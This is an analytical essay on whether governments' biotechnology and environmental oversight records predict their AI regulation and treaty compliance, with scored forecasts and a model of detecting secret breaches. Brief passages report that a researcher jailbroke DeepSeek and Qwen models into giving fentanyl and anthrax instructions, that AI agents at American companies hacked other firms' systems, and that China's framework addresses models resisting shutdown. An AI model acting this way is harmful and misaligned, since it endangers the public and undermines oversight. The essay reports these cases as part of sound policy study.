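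Public awareness of the gene-edited babies is limited. Li (2026), in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*, analysed questionnaires from 1,080 people and found that only 12 per cent of the least educated and 44 per cent of the most educated had heard of the case. This partly supports Drexel and Kelley's claim that China forgets its disasters, although lawmakers plainly did not forget this one.

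The prison sentence is weak evidence for either reading. Almost any government would have punished a man who embarrassed it internationally, whether or not it cared much about safety. Penalties imposed without outside pressure would be more informative, and the Shanghai case is a rare example. The penalties there were minor while the death was secret and became severe after foreign journalists reported it. The optimists can point out that nobody is known to have implanted another edited embryo in China since the ban, but a state that learns of deaths from journalists might not know of such an experiment.

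A comparison with the United States helps show what, if anything, is peculiar to China. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. American regulators found that the researchers had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier patients, and the consent form had left out the deaths of monkeys given a similar treatment. The lead scientist had a financial interest in a company connected with the research, and in 2005 he accepted five years of restrictions on his clinical work. Nearly all of this happened again in Shanghai. The clearest difference is that the American death became public within weeks, while the Chinese one stayed secret for 16 months. These two cases support Drexel and Kelley's argument about concealment more than their argument about appetite for risk.

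### Cloning and modified crops

China's conduct has been steadier on human cloning. At United Nations talks in 2002, it supported a treaty against reproductive cloning, the creation of a cloned baby. The United States, Spain and Italy also wanted to ban therapeutic cloning, in which scientists make cloned embryos for research or treatment without implanting them. China, France and Germany preferred the narrower ban, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning of Human Beings* (2003). The talks produced no treaty, and in 2005 the General Assembly instead passed a non-binding declaration against human cloning in general, which China voted against. The criminal law of 2021 matches China's position in 2002, since it punishes people who implant cloned embryos but not those who study them.

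A forecaster could have predicted the law from the diplomacy nearly twenty years earlier. But a ban on cloned babies, like one on edited babies, required China to give up very little. Because there was never a treaty, the episode also cannot show whether China would have complied with one.

China adopted genetically modified crops early. Its farmers were growing modified tobacco in the early 1990s and insect-resistant cotton from 1997. The government was far more careful about food. In 2009 the agriculture ministry certified two types of insect-resistant rice as safe, but many people objected to eating it and the government never let farmers grow it commercially. American farmers had been planting modified maize and soybeans since the 1990s, but the ministry did not license companies to produce or sell the seed in China until December 2023, when it approved a first group of 26.

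Enforcement was weaker than the rules. In 2005 Greenpeace found unapproved modified rice on sale in Hubei province, and the next year European countries found traces of it in imported food. Ten years later Greenpeace tested maize from fields in part of Liaoning province and reported that 93 per cent of the samples were modified, although growing modified maize was illegal. China was stricter than the United States on modified food crops and looser on early trials of gene therapy, but in both fields farms or hospitals often failed to follow the rules.

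### Smog and the monitors

Researchers have measured the same weakness in air pollution control. In 2013 the central government set four-year targets for cleaner air. It relied on local officials, who also had to deliver economic growth, and many of them protected local factories. Officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled monitors and delayed enforcement. In Xi'an, environmental officials stuffed cotton gauze into air monitors to lower the readings, and a court jailed them in 2017.

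During these years the central government automated the monitoring stations so that data went directly to Beijing, bypassing local officials. To estimate how common false readings had been, the economist Michael Greenstone and his colleagues compared each city's reported pollution just before and just after its stations switched over. Reported levels of PM10, the coarser kind of harmful dust, rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher. Actual pollution could not have risen that much overnight, so the earlier figures must have been much too low.

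From the end of 2015 the central government also sent its own inspection teams into the provinces. By the end of 2017 they had visited every province, and the authorities had disciplined about 18,000 officials. Beijing's average level of fine particles, the most dangerous kind, fell from about 90 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to 58 in 2017. The inspections explain only part of the fall, because the government was also replacing coal boilers and closing factories, and the weather was favourable in the final winter, but local evasion had clearly become harder.

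### A banned gas from eastern China

CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects that layer, required every country to stop producing the gas for such uses by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that global emissions had risen after 2012 by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, apparently because someone was making it again.

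A team led by Matthew Rigby located much of the source in 2019. Monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma detect spikes in the gas when the wind blows from the mainland. Using these measurements and wind patterns, the team calculated that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000. This increase, most of it from in and around Shandong and Hebei, accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The stations could not detect emissions from the rest of China or many other countries, so the origin of the remainder is uncertain.

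Meanwhile 18 Chinese foam makers had admitted to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group based in London, that they used the gas because it was cheaper and worked better. The environment ministry inspected foam factories and closed illegal plants. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, about 10,000 tonnes a year less than in 2014–2017 and probably a little below the level before the rise. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019.

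| Emissions of CFC-11 from eastern China | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | about 7,200 |
| 2014–2017 | about 15,000 |
| 2019 | about 5,000 |

This may be the most useful case in China's domestic record for forecasting how it would keep an AI agreement. It involves a treaty, violations by private companies, and before-and-after figures from outside the Chinese government. The figures again support both sides. Illegal production went on for about five years before anyone outside China noticed, and it fell sharply within two years of the first report. Nobody has shown that the central government knew about the production or approved of it. It had little reason to approve, since the gas saved foam companies some money but only embarrassed the state.

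### Reactors

China has nearly 60 nuclear power reactors and has never reported a serious accident at any of them. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, the government stopped approving new plants for more than a year and ordered safety checks on existing ones. It still has not approved any inland nuclear plants. These precautions slowed the growth of nuclear power in a country short of clean electricity.

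China's National Nuclear Safety Administration does the day-to-day work of overseeing safety, though people sometimes credit international inspection for this record. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors only track nuclear material, and China, as a recognised nuclear power, chooses which civilian sites to offer them. Other experts from the agency review safety at China's invitation, but they can only give advice. The Chinese regulator has its own regional offices, so it doesn't have to rely on a mayor who wants the plant to keep running.

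A 2021 incident at the Taishan nuclear plant in Guangdong shows that outsiders can still be important, because the first public account again came from abroad. Fuel rods leaked radioactive gas into the cooling water, though nobody was hurt. The French company Framatome, which had helped build the reactor, asked the US government for permission to provide technical help, and CNN obtained the letter and reported the problem. Chinese regulators then said that about five of more than 60,000 rods were damaged and that no radiation had escaped. The French part-owner said it would have shut down such a reactor in France, and the Chinese operator shut down the Taishan reactor about a week later.

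### Whether an AI treaty would fail in the same way

Some critics use cases like these to predict trouble for an AI treaty. One target is *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI. It calls for a 20-year halt to the development of superintelligence, licences for AI systems above a certain size, and national regulators independent enough to shut down projects and prosecute people. The critics expect it to run into four problems in China:

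1. Regulators answer to the Communist Party, so they might overlook breaches by a company that the Party favours.
2. Local governments want AI companies for growth and prestige, so they might help them to manage inspections, as Hebei once helped its steelmakers.
3. Companies might evade limits on computing power, for example by training several smaller models below the limit and combining them later.
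4. The government itself might abandon the treaty once China could make enough advanced chips and no longer feared losing access to foreign ones.

The second prediction has the best evidence. The 35 per cent jump in reported pollution shows that local officials falsified data on a large scale while the central government was asking for accurate figures. Falsification became much harder once the data went straight to Beijing. A treaty could include a similar remedy, such as automatic reports from data centres to a national or international body.

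The evidence for the first prediction is more ambiguous. One of the critics' examples is the financial technology company Ant Group. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted its share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start. The episode suggests that Chinese regulators follow political orders, but it also shows that the government can quickly stop one of the country's most powerful companies, as an AI treaty would sometimes require. The regulators' lack of independence would endanger a treaty only if the leadership wanted to break it.

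The third prediction applies to companies everywhere. The critics cite the Chinese retailer Pinduoduo, whose shopping app exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect users' data. But Volkswagen, a German company subject to European law, fitted millions of diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, which American researchers exposed by measuring exhaust on the road. Chinese technology companies may be worse, since they compete fiercely and face weaker liability, but Chinese examples alone cannot establish that.

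The fourth prediction is based on incentives, not on the pollution or foam cases, and it applies equally to the United States. It resembles Downs and Jones's account of why states break treaties. The inspectors who caught Hebei's officials worked for the central government, so they would offer no protection if the central government itself decided to cheat.

### The field or the chain of command

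China's domestic record clearly varies, and a forecaster needs to know why. Its conduct on air quality and CFC-11 changed within a few years, as did how much the central government could see and how hard it pressed local officials and companies. The field stayed the same, so it can't be the whole explanation. If it were, China would be consistently good at nuclear safety and consistently bad at controlling pollution.

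| Field | Who could gain by hiding a problem | Who could detect it without their help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-therapy trials | Scientists, hospitals, companies | Almost nobody until 2026 | Deaths stayed secret until journalists found them |
| Air pollution | Factories and local officials | The central government, after automation | False data, then a large improvement |
| CFC-11 | Foam and chemical companies | Stations in South Korea and Japan | Illegal production, then a rapid fall |
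| Nuclear power | A few state-owned companies | The national regulator, foreign partners | No serious accident reported, one disputed leak |

He Jiankui's career also fits this explanation. Cheng found that He was the largest shareholder in a company in which the city of Shenzhen owned 30 per cent and his university owned the rest. This made the city a business partner of a scientist working in its territory. Sixth Tone adds that ministry guidelines do not always apply evenly in regions that Beijing has given more freedom to pursue growth. Yasuda's comparison of Chinese aviation and food safety also supports the explanation, because a single national agency made flying safer while local governments built food-safety systems that conflicted with one another.

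Even a single ministry can do well in one field and badly in another. China's nuclear regulator is part of the environment ministry, which for years could not get accurate pollution figures from the provinces. The ministry's nuclear inspectors deal directly with a few large companies, while its pollution officials had to work through local governments that were responsible for tens of thousands of factories.

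The two explanations overlap, because the number of companies is itself a feature of the field. The smog and CFC-11 cases are also not independent, since they come from the same years, the same ministry and partly the same provinces. Beijing had also begun to treat pollution as a political priority in this period, and that decision may have changed local behaviour more than the monitors did.

Central control can also fail by itself. When the Wenzhou train collision killed 40 people, the railway ministry both ran China's trains and regulated their safety, and it did not depend on local officials for information. The government abolished the ministry in 2013 and gave its two jobs to separate bodies. A strong central government seems to help only when it wants accurate information and gets it from people who do not also run the industry.

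By this reasoning, China's biotechnology record is a poor guide to AI as a whole but a useful warning about parts of it. The central government can easily watch the few companies that build China's most advanced models, so they are more like reactor operators than hospitals. Smaller developers and data centres are more like the foam factories, because there are many of them and poorer provinces such as Guizhou have courted data centres for investment. Foreign governments would also find AI harder to check than CFC-11. The gas drifted to monitoring stations in two other countries, but training an AI model releases nothing comparable, so they would need access to data centres or records of where advanced chips had gone.

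## Biotechnology records compared with what governments have done about AI

China, the United States, the European Union and South Korea have all done enough about AI to test whether their biotechnology records predict how they govern it. Each government's record is used to forecast what AI rules it would write and how it would enforce them, and the forecast is compared with what the government did up to early December 2026. A forecast is a hit if the government did what its record suggested, and otherwise a miss. If parts of a record support opposite forecasts, scoring it as either a hit or a miss would be unfair.

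### China's rules for chatbots and labels

In biotechnology, China has tended to write binding rules after a public shock and enforce them unevenly. Its ban on implanting edited embryos came a little over two years after He Jiankui's announcement. Going by this record, a forecaster would have expected China to leave AI mostly alone until something went badly wrong, then legislate fast and enforce the law unevenly.

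China issued binding rules on AI without waiting for a disaster. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) describes the first two regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the Communist Party's main internet regulator, issued both before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. It made companies evaluate the safety of their algorithms, although the purpose was to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed people's rights. Rules on generative AI followed in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

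China has done less about the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The government announced plans for a comprehensive AI law in 2023, but its later plans were vaguer, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. In late 2025 the newsletter described an essay by Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who wanted the central government to gain the power to suspend dangerous AI projects after such a law was passed. Zhou complained that the existing rules were weakly implemented and that authority was unclear. The AI Safety Governance Framework, whose third edition came out in September 2026, discusses frontier risks, but it is guidance, not law. The new edition covers AI agents and open-source models (Mills 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*).

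China has vigorously enforced its rules on AI content. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that a national campaign had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content by September and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. Officials in Beijing told platforms to improve their filters, while those in Shanghai pushed platforms to audit themselves. The regulator has also penalised Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the labelling rules, according to Mills. Both apps belong to ByteDance, one of China's most powerful technology companies, so a company's size doesn't guarantee that it will escape penalties.

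The campaign targeted false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar material and harm to minors. Dangerous capabilities got much less attention. In November 2025 a think tank under the industry ministry published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. People without expertise got working attack code from the models in about a third of attempts. The same think tank gave loss of control over AI a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger severe but unlikely in the near term. Officials had this information, so the lesser attention to dangerous capabilities looks like a choice about priorities. In the smog and gene-therapy cases, by contrast, the central government often didn't know what was happening.

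The forecast of uneven enforcement has therefore proved correct, but it was so vague that almost anything China did would have matched it. Every large country enforces some rules better than others.

### Two readings of China's conduct

The most hopeful account of China's conduct is *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. MIRI wants an international halt to developing superintelligence, so it has a strong interest in whether China would join one. The paper lists 13 signals. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping said countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and called for monitoring and emergency-response systems. The September framework covers self-improving AI and reports of models resisting shutdown. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that AI should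 not control nuclear weapons.

Nearly all the entries are statements, and none is a penalty or a binding rule for companies. Xi's words probably count for more than a diplomat's, since officials throughout the system follow his lead. But they are much stronger evidence that China would negotiate than that it would keep an agreement. The list also includes only promising signals, by design.

One entry in MIRI's list is better evidence than the rest because Sheehan proposed the test before anyone knew the result, which is rare in this debate. In August 2024 he wrote that the creation of a Chinese counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes would be an especially strong signal of concern, and that China had made no official statement about creating one. China founded such a body in February 2025. Sheehan had also said that the new body's powers would be revealing, but MIRI's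 list does not describe them.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, takes a very different view of China. In late 2025 he tested DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max with a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier, and got instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax. He asks why a country with so many AI rules does worse on basic safety than the United States, which has few.

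Colville argues that growth and national standing come first. China's central government wants AI to reach 70 per cent of society and the economy within two years, and provincial governments have often overridden safety rules to meet such targets. Colville cites the pollution of the 1990s and 2000s and the neglect of basic safety during the zero-Covid policy. His example from AI is Hello, a bike-sharing company that moved into self-driving cars in June 2025 and announced plans for 70,000 of them by 2027. Within months, one of its test cars ran over two pedestrians in Hunan province.

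Colville predicts how the provinces will govern AI from their record in other fields, and the falsified air-pollution data support that prediction well. His evidence from AI itself is weaker. He does not show that officials in Hunan waived any rule for Hello, and self-driving cars have hit people in America too. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California suspended the company's permit three weeks later. Hunan's response to its accident would be more informative than the accident itself. DeepSeek's weak safeguards are not clearly a provincial matter either, because Colville himself traces China's commitment to open-source models to national policy.

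The comparison with American companies is also dated. The Chinese models were easier to trick in Colville's tests, but American agents have hacked into other companies' systems without being tricked. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported hacks by their own AI agents by September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

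MIRI and Colville could both be right. China's leaders may sincerely fear losing control of AI while companies and provinces cut corners, as they did with CFC-11. A government should give more weight to MIRI's list when deciding whether to open talks with China, and to Colville when deciding how many inspectors a treaty needs.

### Voluntary rules in the United States

In 1974 leading American biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Two years later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, issued guidelines that banned the riskiest experiments and set levels of physical containment for others. Laboratories with NIH money had to comply, and private companies did so voluntarily. Bills to make the guidelines binding on everyone by law failed in Congress, and the NIH began to relax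 the guidelines within about three years as fears faded. In 1986 the White House likewise decided that existing product laws were enough for genetically modified crops. Vermont began to require labels on genetically modified food in July 2016, and later that month Congress replaced the state's law with a weaker national one.

Based on this record, a forecaster would have expected guidelines worked out with the industry, no new federal statute, action by a few states, and a Congress ready to overrule those states.

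In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test early versions of their models (GigaLaw, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). An executive order followed on 2 June, supported by a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems. The government kept the framework confidential, and in September a group of organisations asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

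On 29 September President Trump and the heads of the leading companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that the companies and the president's AI task force agreed on 3 December to deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January.

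The states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The White House has asked Congress to override state AI laws, but in July AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) listed the proposal as not enacted. Congress has been more reluctant to override these laws than it was to override Vermont's labeling law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. As in the argument over European and American precaution, the United States looks much stricter if California's laws are included.

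The Accord is lighter than the 1976 guidelines. The NIH held a public hearing on its draft, published the result, and could withdraw offenders' grants. It withdrew grants from Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who in 1980 gave two patients abroad an experimental gene treatment without his university's approval. The Accord has no comparable penalty.

Another part of the American record suggests the opposite. After someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress required laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins to register with the government and have their staff pass security checks. Under this law, Texas A&M University agreed in 2008 to pay $1 million after it failed to report that laboratory workers had been infected. Among biotechnologies, pathogen research is the closest comparison to AI when the concern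 is mass deaths, so a forecaster could reasonably have predicted from this record that Congress would pass a binding law once AI had frightened enough people. Enough people were frightened by September 2026, when a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, but the government responded with a voluntary accord.

The American record was therefore consistent with either forecast. Federal enforcement can't be scored because the government has no binding safety rules for frontier AI.

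### Europe's strict law and its postponements

The EU has required official approval for releasing any genetically modified organism since 1990. It approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and a later law made companies label food if more than 0.9 per cent of an ingredient was modified. European farmers grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. When traces of an unapproved American rice turned up in shipments in 2006, the EU demanded tests on all long-grain rice from the United States. Anyone judging by this record would have expected a broad AI law with official approval before sale, mandatory labels, firm enforcement and little sympathy for companies that complained.

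The EU did pass a broad law, the AI Act. The Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the final version appeared in July 2024. It bans some uses of AI, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and it requires companies to disclose some uses of AI and label some of its output. A chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. But the Act is milder than the law on crops, because companies don't need official approval to release a general-purpose model and the makers of most high-risk systems will check their own compliance.

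Then the EU postponed the most demanding part, the rules for high-risk uses, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and moved the date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, after agreeing the text with the member states' governments. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

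One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that companies can show compliance by following official European standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026, and the others were still under development.

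Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the original law's requirements for high-risk systems were too demanding and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", since they mostly delay those requirements. The Omnibus did tighten the law in one respect, by adding a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The ban is the ninth of nine listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page and applies from December 2026.

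The EU was slow in both fields, but with opposite effects. Companies needed official approval to sell modified crops, so six years without approvals kept new ones out of Europe's fields. The 16-month delay to the rules for high-risk AI systems instead lets companies sell them with fewer restrictions for longer. A forecaster who correctly predicted that the EU would be slow would still not have known whom the delays would help.

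More recent evidence from biotechnology would have given a better forecast than the famous record from around 2000, which gave no hint that Europe would loosen its rules. In December 2025, about two weeks after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited crops from most of the rules on genetically modified crops. Europe was loosening its rules on both technologies at once, largely because its leaders had begun to worry about falling behind economically.

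It is too early to judge enforcement. Most of the EU's powers to enforce the AI Act began on 2 August 2026, and EU cases against companies often take years.

### South Korea's early law

South Korea's National Assembly passed a bioethics law in December 2003, two years before the Hwang Woo-suk scandal broke, though people sometimes remember the law as a response to it. The law banned cloning babies and selling human eggs, but allowed some cloning of embryos for medical research. A transitional clause let researchers who already had three years' experience of such work continue with the health minister's approval, and Hwang, a scientist at Seoul National University, qualified. In 2004 and 2005 he claimed to have made stem cells from cloned human embryos. The government funded him generously and named him the country's "Supreme Scientist".

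A television programme and young scientists writing online exposed Hwang Woo-suk in late 2005, and his university found in January 2006 that he had faked the results of both of his stem-cell papers. The government then withdrew his licence. In 2009 a court gave him a suspended sentence for embezzlement and for buying human eggs. By then South Korea's National Assembly had tightened the rules on egg donation.

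South Korea passed its biotechnology law before the scandal, which suggests that it legislates early, promotes the industry at the same time and goes easy on it until there is a public outcry. If the law had come after the scandal, we would expect South Korea to wait for an AI scandal before legislating.

South Korea has followed that second pattern with AI so far. The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act combines industrial promotion with duties on safety and transparency, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. Developers must assess and reduce the risks of very large systems, defined partly as those whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets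 AI safety rules, first in world*, reports that officials called these the first legal safety duties for frontier AI. South Korea may be the first country with such duties, but the EU's rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes sexually explicit AI images, mostly of under-age girls, as one of the problems behind the law. These images caused a national outcry in 2024, but the Assembly had been working on AI bills for years by then. The outcry therefore probably explains the date of the vote better than it explains the existence of the law.

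South Korea has deliberately kept enforcement of its AI Basic Act light. The science ministry, which calls its approach "minimum regulation", is generally putting off investigations and fines for at least the first year, except after serious harm such as a death or a violation of human rights. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Amazon's cloud-computing business has praised the emphasis on guidance over punishment as an example for other countries, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*. Because the law covers the company, its praise suggests that the law is not a heavy burden.

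South Korea's AI Basic Act is still changing, with moves both to tighten and to loosen it. Under amendments in force since 21 July 2026, public bodies are to consider AI products first when they buy (Edaily, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*, 2026). Legislators proposed nine more bills between 22 June and 3 August (안, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, 2026). One would let the government designate and supervise models that threaten national security, and another would drop the labelling duty for simple edits such as colour correction.

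### No treaty to keep or break

Governments cannot be scored on treaty compliance for frontier AI because no binding treaty on it exists. The closest thing is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States and the EU have signed it, but China has not. The convention excludes national defence and does not limit how powerful a model may be.

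Other international texts are voluntary. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which committed them to little beyond cooperation. MeriTalk reports that the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 stresses "industry-led voluntary measures". At the New Delhi summit, the American delegation announced that it rejected global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In July the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where the secretary-general called for a global system, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). By the end of September Singapore had proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety.

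Governments negotiating over AI most want to predict treaty compliance. There are no compliance outcomes in AI to compare with the records in biological, nuclear and chemical weapons, so a forecaster has to rely on the older cases alone.

### The score

| Government | What the biotechnology record suggested | What happened by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule-making** | | | |
| China | Binding rules | Binding rules on algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and labels | Hit |
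| China | Rules only after a public shock | First rules came before any AI disaster | Miss |
| United States | Voluntary guidelines (from DNA research and crops) or a binding law (from pathogens) | Voluntary federal accord, binding law in California | Either |
| European Union | A broad, strict law | AI Act | Hit |
| European Union | Little sympathy for industry's complaints | High-risk rules postponed by 12 to 16 months | Miss |
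| South Korea | An early law that also promotes the industry | AI Basic Act | Hit |
| **Enforcement** | | | |
| China | Uneven | Vigorous on content, weak on dangerous capabilities | Either |
| United States | Loss of grants, or fines | No binding federal safety rules for frontier AI | No score |
| European Union | Firm | Most powers only four months old | Too early |
| South Korea | Lenient until a scandal | Fines and investigations mostly deferred | Hit |

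Four of the six forecasts that can be scored are hits. Coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in three. Most of the hits are about writing rules, which is probably the easiest kind of conduct to predict. One hit is about enforcement, and it rests on a grace period that the South Korean government announced in advance.

The record so far does not strongly support either of the arguments that started this debate. Tegmark expected countries to set AI standards out of self-interest. The EU and South Korea have begun to do so, but the American government still relies on promises from companies. Drexel and Kelley thought a serious AI accident was more likely in China. The most alarming publicly known failures have happened at American companies, although a Chinese failure might have stayed secret.

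### Why four cases in hindsight are weak evidence

Anyone writing these forecasts in December 2026 already knows how they turned out. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which people read about an obscure war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told the result rated it as more likely than those who weren't, even when asked to answer as if they hadn't known it. Hindsight can easily distort these forecasts in the same way. Knowing that the United States chose a voluntary accord makes the NIH guidelines look like the natural precedent and the law on dangerous germs look like an exception. If Congress had passed a licensing law for AI in 2026, the germ law would instead seem the natural precedent.

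The score depends just as much on how a forecast is worded. "China will write binding rules" is a hit, but "China will pass a comprehensive AI law" would be a miss, even though the biotechnology record supports it nearly as well, since China passed a general Biosecurity Law in 2020. Splitting the EU's rule-making into two forecasts produced one hit and one miss. A single forecast of "strict rules" could have been scored as either, depending on how the scorer judged the Omnibus.

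A fairer test is whether ranking the four governments by how strictly they regulate biotechnology predicts their ranking on AI. The United States is the most permissive of the four on modified crops, and its federal government also has the lightest AI rules. If the order on AI were random, that match would still occur one time in four. It would disappear if the ranking were based on dangerous pathogens, where the United States would not be the most permissive.

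The four governments are also a very selective sample, because they are the ones whose AI policies people write about most. Including Britain would have made the comparison less clear, since it licenses every fertility clinic but founded an AI safety institute in 2023 without giving it the power to license models.

Even when a government's AI policy matches its biotechnology record, the match may have little to do with biotechnology, because its record in internet regulation often pointed to the same policy and is closer to AI. China's AI rules come from the agency that already policed online content. The EU had already passed a sweeping data-protection law, and the United States had failed to pass a general privacy law while California wrote its own. For these three governments, internet regulation would have been at least as good a guide to AI policy as biotechnology. South Korea is the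 exception. Its privacy regulator fined Google and Meta about 100 billion won in 2022, which would have suggested tougher enforcement of the AI Basic Act than the country has seen so far.

Finally, how governments will regulate AI isn't settled. The EU adopted its first directives on genetically modified organisms in 1990, and in 1996 it still allowed imports of Monsanto's modified soybeans. Anyone rating Europe's policy that year would have called it fairly relaxed about modified crops, but two years later the EU stopped approving them. The AI Act is newer than those directives were in 1996.

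Forecasts written before the outcome avoid the problem of hindsight, and several dates are close enough to test them soon. American companies followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily, which suggests that the AI companies will have their auditors by 31 December 2026 or soon after. The Hwang case suggests that South Korea will extend its grace period beyond January 2027 unless there is a scandal. The EU's older record on crops suggests that its high-risk rules will apply on 2 December 2027 as planned, but its recent conduct on AI suggests another postponement.

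## Secret programmes and what a clean record can show

A government that secretly breaks a treaty has the same clean record as one that complies, until somebody finds out. Every oversight record compared so far contains only what outsiders noticed. A clean record is therefore stronger evidence of compliance when outsiders were more likely to notice a breach, and that likelihood differs enormously between a germ laboratory, a uranium plant and a data centre.

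### The chance of getting caught

Suppose outsiders catch a cheating state with probability d and never accuse an honest one. All honest states then have clean records, and so does a fraction 1 − d of the cheats. The likelihood ratio of a clean record, or how much more probable it is if the state is honest than if it is cheating, is

1 / (1 − d)

The table shows how this changes the estimates of two forecasters, one who initially gives a 50 per cent chance that the state is honest and a more suspicious one who starts at 20 per cent.

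| Chance of catching a cheat (d) | Likelihood ratio | Belief in honesty, from 50% | Belief in honesty, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 59% | 26% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 71% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 91% | 71% |

The d in this formula covers the whole period of the record. If outsiders had a 10 per cent chance of catching a cheat in any one year, and the years were independent, they would have a 79 per cent chance of catching it within 15 years. But the years are rarely independent, because a programme with a good hiding place in its first year probably still has it in its tenth. Fifteen clean years are therefore less reassuring than this calculation suggests.

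A breach also has to become public before an ordinary forecaster can count it. Governments sometimes keep quiet about breaches they detect, since publishing the evidence can show a rival how they got it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, says Washington is usually "loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process. If agencies detect 60 per cent of breaches and their governments announce half of those, the public's d is only 0.3.

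States are sometimes falsely accused, as Iraq was in 2003. Let f be the probability that an honest state gets accused, and d the probability that a cheating one does. The likelihood ratio of a clean record is then (1 − f)/(1 − d) in favour of honesty, and that of an accusation is d/f in favour of cheating. If d is 0.3 and f is 0.1, a clean record raises a 50 per cent belief in honesty to 56 per cent, compared with 59 per cent if honest states were never accused. False accusations weaken the evidence from an accusation more, since it would otherwise prove guilt but here raises the probability of cheating from 50 per cent to 75.

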